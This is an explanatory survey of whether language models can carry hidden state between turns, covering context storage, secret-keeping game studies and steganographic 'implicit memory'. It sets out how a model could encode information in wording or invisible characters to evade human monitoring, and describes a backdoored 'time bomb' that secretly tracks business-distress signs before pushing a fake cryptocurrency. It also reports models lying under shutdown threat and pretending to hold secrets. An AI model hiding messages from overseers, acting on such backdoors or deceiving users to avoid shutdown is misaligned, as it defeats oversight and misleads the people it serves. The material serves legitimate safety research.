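# Whether a language model can pass hidden information to its own later turns

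## Where a language model keeps information between turns

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. In chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, a person types messages and the model writes replies. The model starts every reply afresh, using only the text that the surrounding software gives it, although it appears to the person to remember the conversation. This raises the question, for people who work on AI safety, of whether a model could leave information in its own ordinary-looking replies for a later reply to use, without a human reader noticing. Developers and auditors monitor these systems largely by reading what the models write, so a hidden channel of this kind would weaken their monitoring. Whether a model would have any use for such a channel depends on what else carries over from one reply to the next.

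### How a chat works

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that developers set by training and that stay fixed while people use the model. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Because sampling is random, the same question can get different replies.

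A conversation adds only a record of earlier messages, which the model receives again at each turn. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless." To continue a conversation, a developer either resends the earlier messages with the new one or has OpenAI's servers store and resend them. Anthropic's Claude models work the same way. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, every message and reply accumulates in the context window, which is all the text a model can refer to while it writes, and on recent models that window holds up to a million tokens.

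The transcript is the visible text of the conversation. A later turn is a fresh run of the same model on a transcript that contains its earlier replies. When a user asks a fifth question, for example, the new run receives the first four questions, their answers and the new question. The run's only link to those answers is that they appear in its input, labeled as the assistant's.

The term "hidden state" has two meanings. Machine-learning engineers use it for a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. Here it means information that affects a model's later behaviour and that a reader of the transcript cannot see. Being internal does not by itself make activations hidden state in this second sense.

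### The places that could hold a secret

Suppose a user asks an assistant to think of a number and then tries to guess it. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) studies a similar game, Bulls-and-Cows, in which the host picks a five-digit number and scores each guess. The paper lists the parts of a deployed system that hold data and considers whether each could hold the number. The table follows that list and adds the summaries that replace old turns when the context window fills up.

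| Place | Does it outlast the turn? | Who can read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, but conversations do not change them | The provider, or anyone if the weights are public |
| Transcript | Yes | The user, the developer and the provider |
| Key-value cache (saved intermediate results) | Sometimes, to save time | No person, in practice |
| Private reasoning (text written before the answer) | On many current models, by default | The provider; others usually get a summary at most |
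| Long-term memory | Yes, across conversations | Usually the user |
| Summary of older turns | Yes, in their place | The developer on some systems, only the provider on others |

The weights are the same for all users and don't change during a chat, so they can't contain a number from any user's chat. But every turn runs on the same weights, so a model that leans towards certain numbers will lean towards them again. A later turn can therefore recompute the earlier number from the same weights and text, without any message being passed. Storage is necessary only for a choice that could have come out differently in another run with the same transcript.

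The transcript lasts between turns, but the user reads it. Writing a number there in plain digits reveals it, but unless the model writes the number down, the transcript has no record of it for later turns. Kocakir and Ugurdag start from an earlier formal proof of this dilemma.

### Why the cache adds nothing

The key-value cache seems a more promising place for hidden information, since it sits in the machine's memory, where users don't see it. For each token it processes, a language model computes sets of numbers called keys and values, which it uses when processing every later token. Serving software stores these numbers in the cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. The cache takes up a lot of memory (over 30% of the memory of an A100, a data-centre chip, in one measurement that Kocakir and Ugurdag cite). The software normally frees it when the request ends. Some providers keep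 it for a while, which saves computation if the next request begins with exactly the same tokens and reaches the same machine.

The cache still has no room for a secret of its own. Write W for the weights and x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for the tokens so far. The cache entry at position i is

cᵢ = F(W, x₁, …, xᵢ),

where F is a fixed calculation with no randomness in it. Chance comes in only when the software draws the next token:

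xᵢ₊₁ = S(W, x₁, …, xᵢ, uᵢ₊₁),

where S is the sampling step and uᵢ₊₁ is a fresh random number. The random number affects what comes later only through the token it selects. So if two runs have produced the same tokens, their caches are the same too, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. Anyone who deletes the cache can rebuild it from the tokens, and loses time but no information.

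If the model writes "I have picked my number" in two runs with the same text, the cache cannot hold 40718 in one and 92635 in the other. The activations behind that sentence may favour some number, but they favour it equally in both runs, and a later turn that processes the same words will recompute that preference. A choice specific to one run is lost unless it ends up in a token.

### Private reasoning

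Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the user does not see it. This reasoning is the only place where a model could put a secret number without any trickery. Kocakir and Ugurdag note that the number will be available on the next turn only if the model writes it there and the system keeps the reasoning.

Newer models tend to keep more of their reasoning from earlier turns. On models before GPT-5.6, OpenAI by default carries only the messages forward, while GPT-5.6 models also use whatever earlier reasoning is available. Anthropic keeps the reasoning by default on Opus models from 4.5, Sonnet models from 4.6, Haiku 5.5 and all the Fable and Mythos models; on older ones, the server removes it. Google's models attach an encrypted record of their reasoning, called a "thought signature", to their replies. According to Google's *Thought Signatures*, models from Gemini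 3.5 Flash on use the reasoning from all previous turns if the developer sends those signatures back. Developers can change or clear these settings. Kocakir and Ugurdag found no documentation on whether consumer voice products keep earlier reasoning.

A provider can keep a model's reasoning between turns without showing it to the developer. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer gets either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on the newest models. The conversation also carries a full encrypted copy of the reasoning, which Anthropic's server decrypts at the next turn. OpenAI also offers summaries and withholds the raw text. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the signature is always present and the readable summary is optional. Fireworks AI, which runs models for other developers, instead returns the reasoning in a plain text field.

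On the big commercial systems, the provider can read the model's private reasoning but the user cannot. If the model keeps a secret number there during a game, the player can't see it, but a monitor inside the company could find it with a text search. A model would need to hide information in its visible replies only if the system discards the reasoning, or if whoever it is hiding the information from can also read the reasoning.

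Providers may also remove kept reasoning partway through a conversation. From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI removes a piece of reasoning if someone has edited the conversation before it, and it removes reasoning when the conversation switches to another model family. For some accounts, Anthropic now rejects a request after such an edit unless the developer agrees to drop the affected reasoning. If a model can state a secret in a later turn, experimenters therefore have to establish whether the old reasoning was still in its context before concluding that the visible text carried the secret.

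### Memory files and summaries

Long-term memory carries information from one conversation to another. ChatGPT's version stores facts about the user, who can inspect them, so it is a poor place to hide information. Coding agents, which are models that use tools to work through programming tasks, keep a different kind of notes. At the start of a session, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, loads up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of what Anthropic calls "Claude's notes to itself from previous sessions". The model chooses the wording of these notes. A person can open the file and read it, but in a long project it may go unread.

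An agent on a long task will eventually fill its context window, and the software then shortens the history, which developers call compaction. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a version in which Claude writes a summary and the server drops everything before it on later requests. By default, Anthropic asks the model for "the state, next steps, learnings etc." and warns it that the raw history may no longer be accessible. The model is therefore openly and legitimately leaving a message for a later turn, and developers can read it. For example, the sample code in AWS's *Compaction*, Amazon's guide to the same feature, prints the start of the summary on the screen.

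OpenAI's system carries state and reasoning forward in an encrypted item that is "not intended to be human-interpretable". xAI's *Context Compaction* describes a "single opaque item" that holds a compacted record of the turns along with prior reasoning. An outside auditor with a complete log of such a session would still lack part of the information the model was working from. Inspect, the testing software of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also offers simpler methods. It can delete tool results and reasoning from the history or trim the history, and it can have the model save notes to files before shortening the history.

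### Four conditions for a hidden message

Kocakir and Ugurdag conclude that a model can't store a secret in the transcript without revealing it. This is right for anything written in plain words, but it assumes that the user can read whatever the model can read in a later turn. That assumption is in doubt. Four things have to be true for a model to pass hidden state to a later turn through visible text.

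1. The model has something to record, which the later turn could not have worked out from the transcript anyway.
2. It encodes that information in the visible text.
3. A later turn receives the text and decodes it.
4. Other readers miss it.

Suppose a user asks a model to choose a secret number from one to ten and write a paragraph about otters. The model chooses seven in its private reasoning, which the system discards when the turn ends. The paragraph is accurate, but some arbitrary feature of its wording or layout encodes the number by a fixed rule. The user reads the whole paragraph and has no way to tell that it contains the number. When the user then asks what the number was, a fresh run of the model receives the paragraph, applies the same rule and answers seven.

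Hiding a number in a paragraph about otters for a later turn to recover can fail at any step. The model may never have picked a number, in which case the later turn can only make one up. In all five games that Kocakir and Ugurdag played with ChatGPT Voice, it claimed to have picked a number, but its answers were soon consistent with no number at all. The model may also have picked seven but written the same paragraph it would have written for three. The later turn may apply a different rule to the paragraph, or the user may wonder why it is so oddly written. If the model names seven in most runs regardless of the paragraph, a correct answer is only weak evidence that the paragraph carried the number.

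### A later turn and a separate copy

Once its private reasoning is gone, a model has very little advantage over a separate copy of itself in reading its own earlier messages. A later turn and a copy running in another conversation have the same weights, and neither has any record of the writing beyond the text. Each has to find the hidden information in that text without being told the rule for finding it.

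A later turn and a separate copy of the model differ in how much surrounding material they get. A later turn usually has the whole transcript, including the user's original request, the developer's instructions, all the earlier replies in order, and labels showing which passages are the assistant's. A separate copy may get one paragraph from the middle. *Position* (Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi, 2026) describes everyday ways a model's output comes back to it as input, which the paper calls reingestion. For example, someone asks for code and pastes it into a new session days later, or an assistant summarises an email that another assistant drafted. The text may come from a different user or go to a different model, and somebody may have edited or translated it on the way. The paper uses the term "implicit memory" for state that a model carries between separate interactions in this way, encoded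 in its own output.

Salem and colleagues also point out that a model that gets back a file cannot tell whether it is the latest version. The model can therefore add information to the file over time but cannot reliably remove any, because a deleted mark looks the same as one not yet made. Within one conversation, the order of the replies shows which version is the latest. Compaction makes the two cases more alike, because a model that has only a summary of the early conversation in a later turn is not much better off than one that never saw that conversation.

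### Hiding a message and hiding a calculation

Researchers have used the word steganography, which means hiding information inside something that looks innocent, for several abilities that differ in difficulty. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) defines three of them separately.

In steganographic messaging, a model takes information it already has and hides it in innocent-looking text, called the cover text. The seven in the otter paragraph is an example, because the model only has to pass on the number without computing anything from it.

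Encoded reasoning means working through a problem in a form people cannot read, without trying to make the text look ordinary. For example, a model might add up a column of figures by writing lines of apparent nonsense, each standing for a running total. A reader could not follow the sum but would immediately see that the text was strange.

Steganographic reasoning combines the two. The model works through a problem inside text that appears to be about something else. Schulz and colleagues use a shell game, in which a ball starts under one of five cups and the cups are then shuffled in a series of moves. The model's visible answer deals with an unrelated question, while small features of the text record where the ball is after each move. This counts as reasoning only if the model uses those marks to work out the next position. If it can follow the ball without them and merely writes the positions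 down, it is messaging. Schulz and colleagues therefore compare the result with a no-reasoning baseline, which is how well the model does when it must answer without writing any steps.

To pass on a fixed secret number, a language model only has to hide it in a reply and decode it later. If the secret is a value that changes, such as a count of how many times the user has mentioned a certain topic, the model has to decode the old value at every turn, update it and hide the new one in its next reply.

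## Can a model keep a secret it has not written down?

A person who hosts Hangman thinks of a word and remembers it while someone else guesses the letters. A chat model whose private reasoning disappears after each turn can keep the word only in the transcript, where the player would see it. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a model cannot host the game properly, and Kocakir and Ugurdag start from this proof. Several groups have also tested models on games of this kind, and the models mostly fail. These failures are relevant to hidden messages because a model that left itself a note it could read later in its replies would do much better.

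### The theorem

The conversation runs in rounds. In round t the user sends a message xₜ and the host replies with yₜ, and everything said so far makes up the public history Hₜ = (x₁, y₁, …, xₜ, yₜ). Baldelli and colleagues define four things:

- A *public-only chat agent* draws each reply from probabilities that depend only on the public history and the newest message: yₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ). An ordinary chat model fits this description if the system discards its reasoning.
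- In a *private-state interactive task*, the host privately picks a secret s from a set D at the start, and the rules of the game then determine every reply: yₜ = R(s, Hₜ₋₁, xₜ). In Hangman, D is a dictionary and R gives the places where a guessed letter occurs in the word.
- *Hidden-state consistency* means that there is some fixed secret for which every reply is the one R requires.
- *Public underdetermination* means that the history does not give the secret away early. Until the rules of the game have narrowed the secret to one, at least one other still fits.

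The theorem is that no public-only chat agent can guarantee both consistency and underdetermination. The proof goes as follows.

1. Stop the game at a point where two secrets still fit the history, say "cat" and "car", with "ca_" on the board.
2. Some guess separates them. If the player asks for a T, the rules require "yes" for "cat" and "no" for "car".
3. The history is the same whichever word the host picked, so the agent's probabilities for its next reply are the same too.
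4. Consistency would require those probabilities to make "yes" certain if the word is "cat" and "no" certain if it is "car". One set of probabilities cannot do both, so the agent fails for at least one of the words.

Answering at random does not help, because the agent would still be wrong half the time, whichever word it had chosen. The agent can avoid the problem only if something in the history distinguishes "cat" from "car", and Baldelli and colleagues count that as revealing information about the secret.

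### Favourite answers and spare wording

The proof establishes slightly less than the theorem's wording suggests. It shows that no single way of replying can fit every secret the host might have picked, but the definition of consistency requires only that the replies fit some fixed secret. A model that plays "planet" in every game meets both conditions without private memory, because each later turn recomputes "planet" and its replies depend only on the transcript. The replies always fit "planet", and a player who has never met the model cannot tell which of the words that fit is the secret.

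Real models tend to favour particular secret words. When Baldelli and colleagues asked models to reveal their words, GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, very strongly favoured "planet". The smaller GPT-OSS 20B favoured "python", and two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 favoured "elephant" and "apple". In a medical version of the game, GPT-OSS 120B and the larger Qwen3 both favoured sarcoidosis, a rare disease.

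The theorem does exclude a run-specific choice that nobody recorded, since a later turn cannot tell apart two runs with the same transcript.

The proof does not rule out a record hidden in the wording. The rule R fixes the entire reply, so the host in the proof cannot choose how to phrase it. The rules of Hangman let a real host write either "No T, sorry" or "Good guess, but there's no T". If the phrasing depends on the secret, the histories for "cat" and "car" are no longer identical and the proof fails at step 3. Both words still fit the board, so a player who doesn't know the code has learned nothing. Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful*, describe this as a channel that needs no memory module.

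### How much text a number would need

In Bulls-and-Cows, the host's secret number has five different digits and cannot start with zero, so there are 9 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 27,216 possibilities. Encoding one of them in the host's wording takes log₂ 27,216 ≈ 14.7 bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options.

If the host can phrase each sentence in four equally natural ways, its choice of phrasing carries two bits, and with eight ways it carries three. Encoding the number's 14.7 bits would take eight sentences at two bits each (14.7 / 2 ≈ 7.4) or five at three bits each (14.7 / 3 ≈ 4.9), so one ordinary paragraph would be enough. These are best-case figures because they assume that every phrasing looks equally natural and that the model never misreads one in a later turn.

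The host has to encode the number in its wording before it scores the first guess, and hosts rarely write a paragraph at that point. On these assumptions, a single sentence such as "I've picked my number, go ahead" carries at most three bits. That narrows 27,216 possible numbers to 3,402, and the model would have to choose among those later. A choice among ten options needs only 3.3 bits, or two sentences. If the game requires a one-word reply, the host has no spare wording in which to encode anything.

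### A host that decides as it answers

A host can also play perfectly without ever having a secret. Kocakir and Ugurdag describe a host that, before each answer, lists all the numbers that fit its earlier answers, draws one at random, scores the guess against it and then discards it.

Let C be the set of numbers that still fit, and Cᵣ the subset that would give the next guess the score r. An honest host drew its number at random at the start, so it is equally likely to hold any number in C, and it answers r with probability |Cᵣ| / |C|. The host without a number answers r whenever its fresh draw lands in Cᵣ, which has the same probability. This holds at every turn, so any complete game is equally likely with either host. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated 300 games with each host, and the average was 5.92 guesses for both.

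A host with no secret can also cheat. If it always gives the answer that leaves the most numbers in play, it never contradicts itself, but the average game lasts 8.37 guesses, 41% longer. A player can rule this out only if the host commits to a number before the first guess, for example by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of it.

A well-played game is therefore no evidence that the model stored anything. A better test is to copy the conversation partway through and ask for the number in each copy. If the answers differ, the model was choosing a number as it answered. Matching answers could mean that it had stored a number, but also that it tends to pick the same number in every game. To show that the model had stored a choice made for one game, an experimenter would need answers that agree across copies of that game and differ between games.

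### Hangman and the diagnosis game

In Baldelli and colleagues' Hangman test, the model hosts and a simple program guesses letters. In their diagnosis game, the model plays a patient with a hidden illness and the program asks yes-or-no questions about symptoms. After four turns, the researchers copy the conversation into separate branches. In one branch, the program asks the model to reveal its secret. In the others, it asks about candidates one at a time. There are normally five candidates, made up of the revealed secret and alternatives that fit everything said so far. The model passes if it says yes to the secret it revealed and no to the rest, and did not give the secret away earlier.

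Each combination of model and set-up played 50 games. The "plain" models lost their private reasoning after every turn. Some others kept all of it, and the rest had private notes that the software made them rewrite after every turn. The table gives the percentage of games that each model passed.

| Game and set-up | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, plain | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
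| Hangman, reasoning kept | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Hangman, private notes | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| Diagnosis, plain | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Diagnosis, reasoning kept | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |
| Diagnosis, private notes | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

In Hangman, the same models that nearly always failed as plain hosts mostly succeeded once they had somewhere private to write. The timing of the split made little difference. When Baldelli and colleagues moved it to turn 2, 6 or 8, plain GPT-OSS 120B still passed only 8% to 18% of its games.

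The results of the diagnosis game are less clear. Qwen3 32B did badly even with private notes. Its most common mistake was naming the illness in its replies, which recorded the secret in the visible text but also revealed it to the player. GPT-OSS 20B tended to deny every candidate, including the illness it had just revealed in another branch. In Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B often said yes to several words.

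Baldelli and colleagues also tried four off-the-shelf memory tools, which store and retrieve information from the conversation. They conclude that these do no better than a plain model. That holds for Hangman, but in the diagnosis game GPT-OSS 120B passed half its games with one of them, Mem0, against 26% without it. Recomputation could explain some of this gain. A model that strongly tends to diagnose sarcoidosis may well do so in every branch if it is given the same symptoms again each time. The comparison would need to separate games in which the model named its usual diagnosis from games in which it named another.

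In another set-up, the model had the same private notes but decided for itself when to update them. Its instructions warned that its reasoning would be lost once it replied. Qwen3 32B passed only 6% to 12% of its Hangman games, compared with 76% to 92% when the software required an update every turn. Larger models did better, with Qwen3 235B passing 74% to 92%. A model that often fails to save a word in private notes provided for that purpose seems unlikely to save one in the phrasing of its replies without being asked.

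Commercial products behaved much like the plain models in a brief check on 25 November 2025. Baldelli and colleagues asked ChatGPT (running GPT-5.1), Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to host Hangman, then asked each whether its word had an A in it. All three answered as if they had a word, but admitted when pressed that they had none. Gemini's reasoning summaries showed that it chose "GALAXY" on the first turn but was using "JUNGLE" on the second, when it told the player that there was no A. It offered to restart the game and print a hash of the word only after someone had raised the problem. The hash, a string of characters computed from the word, would hide the word but let the player check it at the end.

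### Games with numbers

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, covered more models with a simpler test. A model thinks of a number from one to ten, and the user asks whether it is one particular number. Each question gets its own fresh conversation, repeated 200 times. An honest host with a number in mind would say yes to exactly one of the ten questions, so the ten rates of "yes" should add up to 1:

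P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1.

For 11 of the 17 models the total was below 0.05, because they said no to almost everything. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o came close to the right total, at 1.085, but this seems to have been luck, since its total was 2.18 with three numbers to choose from and 0.08 with twenty.

That version of GPT-4o also favoured seven, saying yes to it in about 60% of conversations and to six in 20%. When Huang and colleagues nearly eliminated the randomness of sampling, it said yes to seven in about 90%, and the total was 0.985. A model can pass this test without storing a number if it recomputes "seven" every time, so passing does not show that the model remembered a number, though failing can show that it had none.

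Another of their games is a mind-reading trick. The user asks the model to think of four numbers and then to shuffle and discard them in a series of steps. If the steps are followed correctly, the one number left always matches another set aside earlier. Models that answered directly rarely got a match, and the best of them, Llama 3.1 405B, got one 26% of the time. Some reasoning models did far better. DeepSeek-R1 got a match in all 150 attempts and o3-mini in 145. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning text, which gives the model somewhere to write the numbers. The model needs that space only when the user asks for the result. Any four starting numbers lead to a match, so a model that chose none earlier can make up four at that point and work through all the steps, much as the Bulls-and-Cows host can decide as it answers.

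Some failures in these games have little to do with memory. In a version of Twenty Questions, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o pick an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of games. When they told it the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, that rose to only 27.5%. Contradictions alone therefore do not prove that a model had no secret, because a model that has one can also answer wrongly.

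Kocakir and Ugurdag's simulations show how quickly a host without a secret number contradicts itself in Bulls-and-Cows. With an honest host, the first answer typically leaves 3,864 of the 27,216 possible numbers, and the next three leave about 542, 54 and 5. By the fifth guess, there is usually one left. A simulated host that gives plausible scores but ignores its earlier answers has contradicted itself in 12% of games after two turns, 52% after four, 79% after five and all games by turn seven. Taking earlier answers into account helps, but a contradiction can't be undone, so a host that does this on 95% of turns still contradicts itself in 12% of games.

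Their five games against ChatGPT Voice, on 26 November 2026, followed the careless pattern. A web page drew each guess from the numbers that fitted all of ChatGPT's answers so far and read it aloud in Turkish to a phone. The answers narrowed the possibilities at about the rate an honest host's would, until no number fitted them all. This happened at turn 4 in one game, turn 5 in two, and turns 6 and 7 in the others. In one game the first six answers left only 73685. The page guessed it, and ChatGPT replied that two digits were right and in the right place. In another game ChatGPT gave the same score five times in a row.

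When the page prompted ChatGPT for the number at the end of each game, it gave one in four of the five games. Each number contradicted at least four of the scores ChatGPT had given during that game, and one contradicted all eight. In the fifth game it said that it had forgotten the number. Poor arithmetic might explain an occasional wrong score, but it would have to be very poor to get all eight wrong if ChatGPT had held the number all along. The simulated host that best fits these games is consistent with its own history on roughly 30% of turns, although with only five games anything up to 60% is plausible.

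### Belief drift and deferred commitment

A model asked about its secret may come up with the answer only then. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, gave a model ten numbers or ten named things and told it to choose one secretly. Another model then asked yes-or-no questions. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which option it had selected, so that the question did not appear in the game. They treated the reply as a reading of the model's internal belief.

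The models changed their answers at least once in nearly every game. GPT-4o switched on 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with named things. DeepSeek-v3.1 switched on about 38% of turns with both numbers and named things. Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched on every turn with numbers but only 12% with named things. Luo and colleagues concluded that the models' hidden goals drift during a conversation.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that when a model's hidden choice seems to drift, the model may never have made one. Asking the model for its choice adds new text to its input, and the answer reflects whatever the model favours after reading that text. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of taking a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice already existed. If two runs have identical text up to the question, and one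 then names three and the other seven, neither number can have been chosen earlier.

Shkolnikov's experiment used two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model saw ten numbered options and was told to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The experimenter's software supplied that reply and the answers to five later questions, so every run had the same transcript. When the software then asked which option the model had chosen, the model's probabilities were spread across the ten. In a second version, the instructions named one option as the model's secret choice, and both models gave that option about 99.9% of their probability. When asked for the number that option stood for instead of its position in the list, both answered correctly in all 160 cases.

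In the first version, the answers changed under repeated questioning, much like the drift that Luo and colleagues had reported. In the second, the changes almost disappeared. Shkolnikov also had a model pick an option by sampling and wrote the result into the conversation. The model then kept to that choice in about 99% of branches. These models can keep a secret reliably when it is written somewhere in their text.

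The first version's design guaranteed that it contained no run-specific choice. The main finding is the contrast between the versions, which rules out the idea that models simply lose track of a secret over several turns. The comparison of drift is less clear because the scripted answers gradually narrowed the ten options to one, so a model that read them carefully should have changed its answer along the way. Shkolnikov also reports a mistake in matching records and withdrew an earlier interpretation about the wording of the question, but this does not affect the result.

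Luo and colleagues reduced the drift by training Qwen 2.5 14B to keep its answer close to the one it gave at the first check. Switches fell from 37% of turns to 14%. Since the replies in this game are only "yes" and "no", the training most likely made recomputation steadier without giving the model a new place to store its choice.

### Did the models have a chance to hide anything?

When the host's choice is written openly in the text, the host stops denying every possible object, at least when it is not threatened. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) ran Twenty Questions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B, and had each model write its chosen object in a labelled part of every reply. They then made copies of the conversation and asked about one object in each copy. With no threat in the instructions, none of the models ever denied all the objects, which GPT-OSS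 20B had often done when it kept no record of its choice. The test does not cover games in which a model says yes to several objects, so it cannot show that the models were fully consistent. When the instructions threatened to shut down a model that lost, Qwen3 denied every object in 42% of games and Gemini in 27%, while GPT-4o never did. These denials were false because the models had written down an object, whereas a host that had not chosen one could truthfully deny them all.

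A model might have left a record of the secret in the wording of its replies, but in half of the tests in the table below it could not vary its wording.

| Test | What the host could write | Room for a hidden record |
|---|---|---|
| Baldelli and colleagues, Hangman | The board, lives and guessed letters, in its own words | Some |
| Baldelli and colleagues, diagnosis | Yes or no, with an optional short summary | Some |
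| Kocakir and Ugurdag, ChatGPT Voice | A short spoken reply | A little |
| Huang and colleagues, one to ten | A scripted acknowledgement, then yes or no | None |
| Luo and colleagues | Yes or no | None |
| Shkolnikov | Nothing before the final question | None |

The best evidence therefore comes from Hangman and the diagnosis game. In either game, a plain model could have hidden a few bits of information in the wording of its first reply and more in the next. If a later turn had read them, the model would have passed far more often. The plain models failed between 74% and 98% of the time, so without prompting, they did not leave a hidden record that their later turns could use.

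The models also had little reason to try hiding the word in a code. The Hangman instructions told the host not to hint at the word, and a model following them could treat a coded record as a hint. The plain models weren't told that their reasoning would disappear, so they had no reason to record the word elsewhere. The models also weren't told to look for a code in later turns. These studies scored only the answers, so they couldn't distinguish a model that hid its word but failed to read it back from one that never hid anything.

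None of the experimenters asked a model to hide its secret in its text, so the failures are weak evidence of what a model could do if it tried. Few of the models were frontier models. The controlled tests used open-weight models and commercial ones from 2024 and 2025. The only commercial system from late 2026 was ChatGPT Voice, which was tested in five games.

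## Experiments in which models carry state in their own output

Models do much better when experimenters tell them to hide information in their replies and give them a code for it. In Salem and colleagues' *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful*, models set up this way kept a running record of what users had told them, written in characters that take up no space on the screen, and changed their behaviour once the record was full.

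### How the text comes back

Implicit memory requires no memory feature in the software, but the model's earlier output must be included in a later input. If a user reads a reply and never uses the text again, the information in it never gets back to the model.

Between chats, whether a model reads its own output again depends on what people and programs do with the text. Salem and colleagues cite AI features in Outlook and Gmail, customer-service software, newsrooms and students' work, along with a 2025 analysis by the search-data company Ahrefs that found AI content in 74% of new web pages. An assistant that searches the web or answers email will therefore often read text that a model wrote, and sometimes that text will be its own. Models also write the questions in many current benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, so a model being tested may be reading questions that an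 earlier copy of itself wrote.

Text that returns by these routes may be out of date. Suppose a model adds a hidden mark to a document each time it works on it, and the user takes a copy with two marks into two separate chats. The model adds a mark in each chat, so each copy now has three marks, although the model has worked on the document four times. The number of marks in a copy is therefore only a minimum for the number of times the model has worked on the document.

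The same uncertainty about versions stops a model from reliably erasing a mark. If the model only adds marks, it can combine any number of copies by keeping every mark that appears in any of them, regardless of which copy came first or whether it has seen a copy before.

### Capacity, visibility and survival

An encoding has to hold enough information, go unnoticed and survive any changes to the text before the model reads it again. Salem and colleagues describe a trade-off between these requirements and compare two classes of encoding.

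Models can easily write and read invisible characters, some of which can hold a lot of information in very little text. A simple program can find and delete these characters, and AI providers increasingly filter them out, although removing all of them can break legitimate formatting.

Variations in ordinary wording typically hold only a few bits per sentence, but they are more likely to survive routine processing, and a reader may have no reason to suspect them. However, the model has to follow a more complicated rule while still writing a sensible reply. A model can also encode information in the content of a reply instead of its wording. Zhou and May (2026) found in *Conceptual Steganography* that such patterns survive rewording better than keywords do, though much less well if the rewording program knows the strategy.

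### From a counter to an eight-bit record

The first experiment in Salem and colleagues' paper is a counter. In every reply, the model copies any invisible marks from the input and adds one. A reply with five marks therefore comes at the end of a chain of at least five interactions.

The second is a conditional counter, which goes up only when the input is about profit. In the paper's example, the reply to a question about last quarter's profit has one mark, and the reply to a question about the number of employees has none. A third question, about a profit report, already includes one mark from before, so the reply has two. The paper gives only this example and no success rate. A counter is an easy case because all the marks are the same. Recording several different facts requires marks with different meanings, and early models without reasoning had limited success with that.

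In the main experiment, a model with a backdoor records eight facts. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately builds into a model. Most backdoors respond to a single input, such as a code word. Salem and colleagues call theirs a "time bomb" because it responds only after a series of interactions has met all of its conditions.

The conditions are eight signs that a business is in trouble, among them a net loss, a tax lien and missed wages. The model has to recognise them by meaning, since users may describe them in any words. Each sign has its own position in an eight-bit record, which starts as eight zeros. Write hₜ₋₁ for the record that arrives with the input and sₜ for the signs in the current message. The model's reply should then contain

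hₜ = hₜ₋₁ ∨ sₜ,

where ∨ means that a position holds a 1 if either record has a 1 there. If the first message mentions a net loss, the record becomes 10000000. If the next mentions a cash shortage, it becomes 11000000, and a third message with no new signs leaves it unchanged. When all eight positions hold a 1, the model recommends an invented cryptocurrency called Tutankhamoolah to the owner of what is by then a failing business.

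### The test with instructions

An attacker could set this up by writing the hidden instructions an app gives its model. To test this, Salem and colleagues put the code, the eight signs and some worked examples into the instructions, then ran each model on 999 inputs. A third had no earlier record, so the model only had to set the right bits. A third had a random record, which the model had to carry forward and update. The rest had a full record, which was meant to trigger the recommendation.

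The table gives the percentage of replies with all eight bits correct, then how often the model recommended the coin when it should have (correct activation) and when it should not have (false activation).

| Model | Setting bits | Carrying bits | Correct activation | False activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 30.3 | 98.2 | 29.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.3 | 26.7 | 100.0 | 17.0 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 26.4 | 31.2 | 75.4 | 13.2 |
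| o3-mini | 60.4 | 52.3 | 79.0 | 0.5 |
| o4-mini | 64.3 | 67.3 | 92.8 | 0.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 56.2 | 74.5 | 99.7 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 65.5 | 78.7 | 99.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 65.8 | 81.1 | 99.1 | 0.2 |

The first three models answered without reasoning and did far worse at keeping the record. The best of them scored less than half as well as the weakest reasoning model on setting, but on carrying it scored 31.2% against o3-mini's 52.3%, or about 60% as much. Salem and colleagues write that it scored less than half as well on both, which is incorrect for carrying. GPT-5.2 gives the cleanest comparison because only the amount of reasoning changes. It carried the record correctly 31.2% of the time with reasoning off and 78.7% with medium reasoning.

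Salem and colleagues think that reasoning lets a model check for each sign and update the record before it answers. They couldn't confirm this because OpenAI does not release the raw reasoning. If they are right, these models keep a hidden record well only when they first work it out in reasoning that OpenAI can read.

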